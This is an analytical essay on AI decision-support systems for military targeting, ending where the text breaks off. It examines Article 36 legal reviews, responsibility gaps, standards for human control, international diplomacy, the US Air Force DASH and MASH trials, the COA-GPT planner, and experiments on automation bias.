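Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can read that phrase as either including or excluding software that recommends strikes but does not fire weapons.

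On the narrow reading, Article 36 covers only the things a force uses to do harm and how it uses them. Planning software helps people decide, as maps and radios do, and states do not review maps as weapons. The harm comes from a bomb that has passed its own review, and a person bound by the targeting rules orders its release. This reading also keeps the review duty manageable, which is also an argument for limiting Directive 3000.09 to weapons.

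The drafters included methods of warfare as well as weapons, and the broad reading starts there. A method of warfare is a way of using force, and a military that attacks whatever a chain ranks highest has adopted a new way of choosing what to attack. Using such a chain could clearly be unlawful. If it could not tell dairies from depots at all, commanders who relied on it would be attacking indiscriminately, and no one would discover this by reviewing the bomb.

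The broad reading fits the article's purpose better for interdependent systems, and the narrow one for a stand-alone classifier. But the treaty does not draw this line, and governments have not agreed on one. *Pathways to Action*, produced in February 2026 by a summit in the state-led series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), calls for legal reviews of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI". This wording repeats the treaty's terms and so leaves each government to interpret them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to review decision-support systems as a means or method of warfare would settle the matter for the United States, which is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons under its own policy.

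Even a government that prefers the narrow reading has a reason to test its software. It could hardly claim to do everything feasible to verify targets if it had never measured how often the chain nominated the wrong targets.

Reviews of AI also go out of date. Pouw and Pijpers ask whether an Article 36 review can deal with a system that adapts and may behave differently after the review. Even if no model adapts, a review of the whole chain would have to be at least partly repeated whenever the headquarters replaced a model, which could happen often under the US strategy of January 2026.

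### Whether anyone is responsible

Suppose the commander approves the strike and it kills the dairy's workers. *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) sets out when a person deserves moral blame for such harm. The person's action must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it. The person must also have intended the harm, foreseen it and done nothing (recklessness), or failed to consider it (negligence). They must have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. People who were misinformed are not to blame, unless they kept themselves from learning the facts.

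The commander was misinformed. The engineers who built the detector may not have known that its labels would feed a target list. Whoever set the confidence threshold may have assumed that a later component would catch mistakes. Human decisions led to the deaths, but if each of these people acted with ordinary care, nobody meets all of Devitt's conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

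The idea is older than military AI. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology cited by Devitt, named four ways in which computers obscure accountability: many people contribute to a system, everybody treats bugs as normal, users blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) adds a group that the debate tends to overlook. Integrators are the project managers, engineers and lawyers who stand between developers and users and fit an AI system into an existing organisation. In the depot example, integrators connected the detector to the component that nominates targets. That was probably the most important decision of all, but an inquiry looking for a defective product or a reckless officer would miss it.

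Müller and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to establish that a decision to go to war was a failure, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Targeting errors are easier to establish when a strike destroys the wrong building. An omitted option is more like a decision to go to war, because a pumping station that nobody attacked leaves no wreckage to investigate.

A common reply is that command responsibility already covers these cases, because commanders have always answered for things they did not see and AI gives them no new excuse. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) sees the most pressing danger as commanders using these systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. If so, theorists who claim there is a responsibility gap may be giving commanders that pretext.

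In criminal law, the reply is weaker than it sounds. Command responsibility in the strict sense makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly trusted a label has not committed one. The commander is directly responsible for ordering the strike, but a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake seldom qualifies. The state remains responsible for any breach of its obligations. The same would be true if the false report had come from a human informant, so the gap in individual criminal liability is not new. A chain could still widen the gap by producing more mistakes in which everyone involved acted honestly.

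The reply works better as a rule about what commanders must do beforehand. Devitt quotes Miller's definition of meaningful human control as the control commanders need to meet their existing obligation to prevent violations by their forces. They must understand a system's purpose, capabilities and limits, and restrict where and for how long it operates. On this view, a commander who cannot find out how the chain fails should not use it near civilians. The commander is then at fault for adopting the chain rather than for approving one strike, and much of the gap closes. But this holds only if the commander was free to refuse the chain, and a brigade commander whose headquarters has rebuilt its staff work around it may not have been.

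### Blame that falls on operators

Devitt worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. Armed forces tend to attribute civilian deaths to bad apples, who meant to kill civilians, or mad apples, who could no longer judge what they were doing. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, decent and competent people whose organisation puts them where they cannot decide well, and who afterwards take the blame. They become "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car built to absorb the impact.

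Her main example is a civilian one, the 2018 crash in which an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, reverted to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, grabbed the wheel about 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber had made the system less sensitive because frequent warnings distracted its test drivers, and the year before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator faced criminal liability, but Uber did not.

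The case only partly supports Devitt's argument, because the operator was also at fault. Devitt accepts that someone watching the road could have prevented the death. But she argues that researchers have known since the Second World War that people cannot monitor a mostly reliable machine for hours. British radar operators in that war missed more signals the longer they watched. An organisation that relies on such monitoring shares the fault when the monitoring fails.

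A military commander has more power than a test driver and may have helped to choose the system, so the comparison fits junior staff best. The analyst who clicked "confirm" on the dairy is easy to identify from the log, but whoever chose the threshold two years earlier may have left the service. The analyst may also feel guilty regardless of any inquiry. This is known as moral injury, and Devitt thinks armed forces should treat it as a risk of the system's design.

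Devitt proposes two remedies. Researchers who interview operators about how they make decisions would also ask them who they think is responsible for each decision, and forces would assess AI systems for psychological hazards as employers assess workplaces for physical ones. These measures would produce useful warnings before an incident, but they would not make a court or a minister look further up the chain of responsibility afterwards. That would require a force to record in advance who was responsible for each connection and threshold. REAIM's 2026 document encourages something close to this, with clear lines of individual responsibility across a system's whole life and accountability for omissions as well as actions.

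### One approval under two standards

The two main standards for human involvement are easier to compare using a single case. An officer's screen shows a depot nominated as a target, with a confidence score, a low estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. The officer approves the nomination eight seconds later.

The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", concerns whether a system's design allows people to exercise judgement. It comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not cover ranking software, so this argument only borrows its wording. If the screen has links to the evidence, a button for rejecting the nomination and no countdown, the design probably meets the standard, even though the officer opened none of the evidence. Because "appropriate" is flexible, a defender could also argue that the commander exercised the judgement earlier, when setting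 priorities and thresholds.

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, so whether the approval meets the standard depends on which version applies. Under Miller's, it could do so in an empty desert if the commander knew the chain's error rate there and had limited where and when it could be used. Beside a village, it would need further limits or closer supervision. A campaigner who wants a person to deliberate over every attack would reject the approval in both places. Britain's "context-appropriate" version is closer to the American standard than its wording suggests. Müller and colleagues quote a critic who calls the British directive "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and finds that it lacks meaningful human control.

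If the same officer had spent forty minutes on the depot's folder that afternoon, and at ten past two only checked that nothing had changed, eight seconds would be enough under either standard. The length of the approval matters less than what the officer already knew. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan fears that faster targeting makes judgement procedural rather than reflective, and an approval given without such preparation is an example.

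Some writers think human control is the wrong thing to demand. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and that armies and businesses have not usually insisted on human control when delegating work to tools. It proposes judging instead whether a system is being used as its designers intended and within the law. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* rejects the intuition that higher stakes make a human in the loop more necessary, since a crisis leaves little time to notice and correct errors. Both are good objections to relying on an officer to catch errors in the moment. But they make design and testing more important, and the auditing firm BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* doubts that these are enough. Agents built on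 language models pursue goals and remember what has happened, so neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can fully explain a particular result. This applies more to a chain of agents than to a chain of fixed components, whose errors a headquarters can measure beforehand.

Neither standard, as usually stated, requires anyone to consider the pumping station ranked fourth. An officer could study the depot for a week, satisfy even the strictest campaigner, and still attack it when the pumping station was an equivalent but less dangerous target.

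### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

The same technology could help commanders meet their duties. Devitt summarises a 2023 study by Lewis, of the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States, which examined more than 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm. It sorted them into twelve pathways, some involving misidentification and the others collateral damage, and found four places where AI might have helped:

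- People walk into the area while the crew is concentrating on the target. Software watching the surroundings could raise an alert.
- The collateral damage estimate no longer holds. Software could compare it with images taken just before the strike.
- The intelligence is right but the crew is following the wrong object, such as a civilian car that has changed places with the target's. Better surveillance software could notice the switch.
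- A protected symbol does not show up on infrared sensors. Software could look for it in other images and warn the operator.

In each case the software gives someone a reason to stop. It does not nominate or rank anything, so the person's options stay the same. It is also directly relevant to the duty to call off an attack when the facts change. The legal argument can even favour using AI here. If attackers must take every feasible precaution and the aircraft already has a reliable system for detecting civilians, leaving that system switched off becomes hard to defend.

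The study examined past incidents, so it shows where a warning would have been useful, not how many lives such software would save. The benefit also depends on how a force builds the check. A civilian detector adapted from the same model that labelled the target may miss the same things. Devitt points out that the system will be worse at seeing schools and clinics if engineers spend little time labelling them and most of it labelling military equipment. If the detector raises too many false alarms, its users may turn down the sensitivity, as Uber did.

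### Redesigning oversight

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in October, Summers (2026) tries to connect these protective uses with the demand for speed. He focuses on decision-support systems that combine intelligence and nominate and prioritise targets. He argues that Western forces cannot target at machine speed while keeping their current model and standard of human oversight. They designed that oversight for decisions people made at human speed, whereas AI produces its output before anyone can question it. Summers also opposes dropping oversight, because restraint in the use of force helps hold the Western alliance together and give it influence. He therefore wants governments to redesign oversight.

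Summers takes his most useful distinction from British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The legal question has fairly well-defined rules, but no rule settles the policy question. A lawful strike may anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, divide a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human, before they fully integrate these systems. He also wants the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight.

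In the depot example, some of the time saved by software could be spent having it gather evidence against each nomination, such as the lorries' timetable, a public map and the distance to the nearest school. Officers would spend less time collecting information and more time judging whether the strike was wise. This would probably be better than asking the same few people to check ten times as many targets or letting nominations through by default.

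However, reserving the "should we" question for people is harder than it looks. A ranking of targets already answers part of it, because somebody had to decide how much a damaged alliance or an angry village counts against a destroyed depot. If the weights leave out those harms, the chain will rank politically disastrous targets highly and a tired adviser will have to catch them. If the weights include them, part of the judgement that Summers would reserve for people has been automated. An allied agreement would therefore have to cover the weights and the rejected options as well as the final approval.

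A sceptic might also object that an enemy without such scruples will be faster. Summers answers that legitimacy is a strategic advantage, and that losing it can outweigh a tactical gain. This argument has considerable merit, especially for a coalition that depends on other countries' bases and intelligence. It is less persuasive to a force that expects to lose the battle next week, since that force would feel the effects of delay immediately but might not feel the loss of legitimacy for years.

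### What governments have agreed

There is little international agreement on these systems. REAIM's 2026 document, from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, states that AI-enabled decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should depend on the context, the function, the system's characteristics and human factors such as training and fatigue. The mention of fatigue is welcome because most official texts assume the human is always alert. But the depot chain would meet the requirement to support rather than replace human judgement, because it replaces nobody. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that words such as "support" and "assist" assume a benefit to human decision-makers that these systems do not always bring.

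The document is not legally binding. Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, compares support for the three summits' texts.

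| REAIM text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | 45 | No | No |

China declined to sign the 2024 text mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. The 2026 text omits that commitment, but China still did not sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The lower number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that governments object to the sentence on decision support.

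Vaguer texts have won wider support in the UN General Assembly. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A second resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 on 1 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The United States had voted for the 2024 text.

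The second resolution set up an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting on military AI under UN auspices. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes participants' discussion of decision-support systems that recommend courses of action. The options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Participants reached no consensus, though most wanted more talks. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. In November the UN adopted a resolution on military AI by South Korea and the Netherlands for the third year running, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), a report on the South Korean government's website.

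Negotiations on autonomous weapons are further along but address a different problem. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to work on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Even a strict treaty on such weapons would probably not cover the depot chain, because an officer approves each strike.

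## Experiments on machine-generated plans and recommendations

A commander may lawfully rely on software if the reliance is reasonable, which depends largely on how often the software is right. Armed forces and researchers have started to test such software, usually by timing it against people and counting how many of its options would work. The best-known measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. Programmers build tools there, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try them in simulated combat.

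### The DASH trials

DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on matching weapons to already identified targets. In the fuel depot example, this step pairs the depot with an aircraft and a bomb. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do the work unaided, then built software to help them. Finally, the Air Force compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality.

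The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports initial results. The AI tools answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools were roughly as accurate as people. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment to the algorithm "would have raised" this to over 90%. The wording suggests that the higher figure is a projection rather than the result of a second test.

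Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced its plans in about eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for the crews, but its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. Claude thought two weeks was too short to build in proper checks, and expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

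He also counted ten machine plans to the crews' three, about three times as many rather than 30 times. Both counts may be correct, since the total depends on how long the software runs and on what counts as a separate option. But a count that can vary tenfold with the method of counting is a poor measure of usefulness. Extra options also give less protection than their number suggests, because they may share the same error. If each of three options has a 30% chance of being invalid and the errors are independent, all three will be invalid 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the software has ignored the weather, one bank of cloud can rule out all three.

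The first DASH round, in April 2025, tested tools that help crews decide which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable. The AI sped up battle staff decision-making sevenfold, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Crews first played a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to Executive Gov. People usually do better on a second attempt, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the crews use the prototypes first.

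DASH 3, later in 2025, was more ambitious because the tools had to generate complete plans, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences it would need. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley (2026) reported for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the best tools produced plans in less than a minute and that 97% of those plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

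This is the strongest published evidence that machine plans can be better as well as faster, but the comparison is biased towards the machines. It compares the best tool with typical human performance, and the best crews may have done much better than 48%. Henley does not report how many plans the judges assessed, who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The human result is also surprising, because trained battle managers produced more bad plans than good ones. They may have been under unusual pressure, or the judges may have been strict, and the 97% is hard to interpret without knowing which.

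DASH 3 did not settle the problem with clouds either, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said that his team had observed no AI hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. That is encouraging, but it is harder to notice when software omits something than when it invents something.

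### Reviewing 6,000 options an hour

One DASH 2 vendor produced 6,000 solutions in an hour, so a person reviewing them at the same rate would have 0.6 seconds for each. At a more realistic minute each, the review would take 100 hours.

An officer would not have time to read every option even for a single problem. With 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, each problem has around 300. An officer who must deal with 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each, which at 30 seconds per option is enough to read six of the 300, or 2%. Something has to choose those six before the officer looks. Collins (2026) reported in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the software in DASH 2 did this by ranking its recommendations according to the situation and the commander's intent.

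The ranking therefore matters more than almost anything else about such a tool, yet the published DASH results do not measure it. A valid option is one that would work, but it may not be the best one available. A tool whose options were all valid could still rank the depot second and the safer pumping station fourth. The Air Force could test the ranking on a handful of problems by having experienced officers read all 300 options in random order and choose the best. At 30 seconds per option, this would take two and a half hours per problem. The Air Force could then count how often the officers' choice was among the software's top three.

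Ohlund explains in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that with a human on the loop, the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and the person "will then just make some final decisions". The Air Force's doctrine note uses "human on the loop" for a system that proceeds unless someone vetoes it. In Ohlund's version, the person chooses only from what the computer has put forward, although it sounds safer because nothing happens without a decision.

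### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the tools from the separate DASH rounds in a trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). The first tool recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and the third added supporting forces for each ranked pair of action and means. A program called an orchestrator passed data between them. The connected tools are an interdependent AI system in the sense used here, and the trial is the closest thing to a public test of one. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Ohlund wanted the system to give commanders a "menu of decisions".

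The main published result is an estimate by one officer, Captain Adam Sochia. He said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. By then, his team had also had a week's practice, with the developers sitting behind them and changing the tools in response to their comments. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quoted Ohlund as saying that data analysis was "ongoing". Ohlund reported faster decisions but didn't say how many of the plans were valid.

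The results of the earlier rounds are not enough to calculate that figure, because errors accumulate from one tool to the next. Suppose each of the three tools is right 90% of the time when its input is correct, and no tool corrects an earlier tool's mistake. The final plan is sound only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if each tool were right 97% of the time, the plan would be sound only 91% of the time. A later tool might catch some mistakes, for instance by finding that no aircraft can reach the target, but only a test of the whole chain would show how many.

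Each MASH simulation used tools from different teams, but this variety offers little protection because the tools in the chain did different jobs. Two tools from different companies can check each other when they do the same job.

| Trial | What the software did | Speed | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 (2025) | Matched weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | About the same as people; 70% in one case |
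| DASH 3 (2025) | Generated complete plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% for the best tools, against 48% |
| MASH (2026) | Ran three functions in a chain | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's estimate | No figure in the Air Force's account |

Nearly all of these figures come from the people who ran the trials, and the companies involved hope to sell their tools to the Air Force. The figures may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them, and the organisers chose which to publish. The trials were also partly workshops for improving the software, which helps developers but makes the tools hard to measure because they keep changing. Meanwhile, the Air Force is preparing for operational use. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force designed DASH so that successful tools could move to classified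 networks. The article describes how the crews and companies worked together in the latest round but includes no results for speed or validity.

### How COA-GPT writes a plan

The companies kept the intellectual property in their DASH 2 tools, so outsiders know little about how the tools work. COA-GPT, an early experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, is much better documented. The name comes from "course of action" and GPT-4, the OpenAI language model it uses. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used in-context learning, which means they put everything the model needed into its instructions rather than retraining it.

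1. The researchers tell the model that it is a commander's assistant and give it short extracts from doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. It may use two orders: move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
2. The user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their exact positions. One version also accepts a map image.
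3. The model writes a plan with a name, a short explanation and one order for every friendly unit.
4. Software draws the plan on a map. The user types corrections, and the model rewrites the plan.
5. Once the user approves the plan, a simulator plays it out several times and records the score and the losses.

The first four steps take a few minutes, mostly for the user to read and respond.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back across. They generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. They compared the results with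 those of earlier programs that had learned by trial and error over many simulated battles, and with those of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

Even without human corrections, the text-only version had a higher average score than the earlier programs. After corrections, the best version scored 3.4% below the expert's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert and the other programs could adjust throughout the battle. If so, the comparison was somewhat unfair to COA-GPT, and part of the expert's advantage came from being able to react when the plan went wrong.

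The 50 simulations per version are closer to five observations than to 50, because the game is mostly deterministic and repeating a plan gives much the same result. The researchers also used the same two human corrections for every plan, to keep the comparison consistent. In one, they told the aircraft to attack the enemy's aircraft. In the other, they sent the scout to a particular bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery. These corrections already contain much of a plan, so the higher scores may reflect the researchers' knowledge of the scenario as much as the model's ability to improve a plan with a commander's help.

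The enemy was also easier to plan against than a real one would be. Its ground units moved to fixed defensive positions, its aircraft flew a set patrol, and COA-GPT had their exact locations. A real staff would have to locate an enemy that was trying to mislead them. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that this was simplistic and leave other terrain and a more capable enemy to future work.

### What the score leaves out

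Under this scoring, a unit that crosses the river, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed earns 10 points (10 + 10 − 10), while a unit that waits safely on the near bank earns nothing. The published list includes no points for seizing the objective. A plan could therefore score well even if it led to heavy losses on both sides and failed to take the objective.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, likens COA-GPT's count of enemy losses to the "body count" that US commanders mistakenly used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the body count to please their superiors, and it did not measure the enemy's determination to continue. He cites a later survey in which only 2% of American commanders thought it was an effective measure. A planner guided by such a score might also overlook a manoeuvre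 that went around the enemy and made most of the killing unnecessary.

Gallitelli's broader objection draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the accidents, delays and misunderstandings that make simple things difficult in war, and he thought that courage and the will to fight mattered as much as numbers. COA-GPT's measures include neither. They count every loss equally and omit civilians' attitudes and the long-term results of the battle. Gallitelli fears "tactical overfitting", in which software produces plans that are excellent in the simulator but fail outside it. He also warns that precise scores may lead commanders to underestimate whatever the software cannot count.

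Goecks and Waytowich could reply that they were only comparing algorithms, which requires a common score. That is a fair defense of a laboratory test, but Gallitelli's criticism becomes much stronger if a headquarters uses a similar score to decide which plans a commander sees.

Researchers could add a lot of friction to the existing game by hiding a third of the enemy units, delaying some orders and closing a bridge halfway through. If COA-GPT's score then fell much further than the expert's, Gallitelli's argument would have experimental support. The will to fight is harder to add, because a simulator would need a rule for when frightened soldiers give up, and the researcher would have to assume the answer in writing that rule. This is a reason to trust machine scores more on range, fuel and timing than on whether an enemy will surrender.

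Gallitelli does see advantages in a generator, which works in seconds and could offer dozens of alternatives when a human staff usually has time for two or three. Those alternatives would be of little use to a commander if they were all versions of the same frontal attack. The COA-GPT experiment doesn't establish that a generator can offer dozens of distinct plans, because it requested one plan at a time and compared the plans' scores rather than how much their tactics differed.

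### From one model to a planning chain

Researchers expect plan generators to take over more of the planning process. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a companion paper to COA-GPT, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine software that creates, analyses and compares plans all at once, while people adjust them and make the final choice. In their example, a fictional major whose communications are jammed receives three new plans from the software, ranked by expected success. The major analyses only the top two, so the ranking has in effect eliminated the third, although the story is meant to show the system working well.

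*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) describes a complete chain of this kind. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry. Software first turns digital maps and weather data into a terrain analysis. Another component combines this analysis with enemy doctrine and reports of the enemy to estimate where unseen units are likely to be. A language model extracts the mission from the higher headquarters' order. Further components generate possible plans, play them against the enemy's likely plan, and recommend one based on its probability of success, expected losses and reliability.

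The enemy map sensibly uses solid lines for units that somebody has observed and dashed lines for those the software has inferred. Park and colleagues want the system to explain each recommendation, and they insist that a human commander keep the final authority. They also recognise that a mistaken analysis of the mission makes flawed plans much more likely.

The paper contains no experiments, however, and leaves validation by simulation to future work. Its claim that current AI can "generate all possible CoA options" is therefore untested, and it is implausible for anything larger than a simple game. It is also unclear whether the simulated battle would preserve the distinction between observed and inferred units that the solid and dashed lines show. If the simulation treats an inferred artillery battery like an observed one, a plan may win by destroying guns that do not exist, and the commander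 will see only a high probability of success.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model that generates friendly plans could also generate the enemy's, provided it has learned the enemy's doctrine. This shortcut could make the problem worse, because a tactic that the model never generates for its own side may also be missing from the enemy's. The recommended plan would then keep succeeding in simulation because the simulated enemy would never try the move that defeats it.

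### Language models as wargame players

Human staffs face a milder form of this problem when colleagues play the enemy in their wargames. Language models could soon play the enemy instead. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reported a senior Air Force official's prediction on 30 November that AI would transform military wargames.

The greatest concern about using models to simulate the enemy is escalation. If the simulated enemy is too aggressive, restraint will look dangerous and the staff may choose to strike first. An enemy that is too meek will make an aggressive plan look less risky than it is. Either error would distort the comparison between plans, even if the software that wrote the plans worked perfectly.

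In a 2026 study, *AI Arms and Influence*, K. Payne had advanced language models play the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. According to Park and colleagues, the models could respond to an adversary, generate strategies and assess how a crisis might escalate under uncertainty. They take this as a sign that language models may become important in wargames and decision support.

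That conclusion needs more than evidence of sophisticated reasoning, because a model can reason fluently towards a disastrous decision. Park and colleagues don't report how often the models chose to escalate, whether experienced people made similar choices in the same scenarios, or how much the choices changed when someone reworded the instructions, all of which a staff would want to know. They also cite the study for experiments on the conflict between Iran and Israel, but its title mentions only simulated nuclear crises, so their summary may have combined two pieces of work.

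Better experiments could answer most of these questions, but they could not show whether a model predicts what real leaders would do in a nuclear crisis. There have been very few such crises, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers have almost nothing to compare the simulations with. Human wargames have the same limitation, but their players can be embarrassed, frightened or stubborn in ways that resemble a real leader's, whereas a model has only learned from text about such people.

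For conventional operations, a headquarters could run a more useful check by having experienced officers play the enemy against a sample of plans that had beaten a machine opponent, without showing them how the machine had played. If the officers regularly defeated plans that the software had rated as 90% likely to succeed, the commander would know to disregard that figure.

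## Experiments and surveys on people who receive machine advice

A commander may rely on a machine's figure despite good reason to disregard it, or may reject a figure that is right. The published DASH results do not show how crews treated individual recommendations. Other researchers have studied this by giving people advice and recording whether they change their minds. Researchers have also surveyed officers about what they would trust, but the answers are weaker evidence of what officers would do.

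### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes two kinds of error. A person commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as a nomination to strike a dairy, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as overlooking a pumping station that the software left off the screen. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

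To measure automation bias and aversion to machine advice, researchers ask a person a question, show advice that they have randomly made right or wrong, and let the person keep or change the answer. The most informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first answer. A person who switches from a right answer to a wrong one shows automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice counts as aversion, although the person may just be confident in the answer and not averse to machines.

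### Nine countries and one aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment on machine advice with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons.

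Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds that counted. After each first answer, a supposed team member recommended an identification. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and either right or wrong. This made eight conditions, plus a ninth in which participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

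How often people changed their answers after receiving AI advice varied with their background in AI, an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The rates include switches to both right and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. The estimate for the top of the range is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

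Some of the reliance was sensible, since people who are bad at a task ought to take more advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. A human adviser described as well tested persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, people preferred the AI.

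Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten and also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from time pressure and how much from the reduced view.

### The same task at West Point

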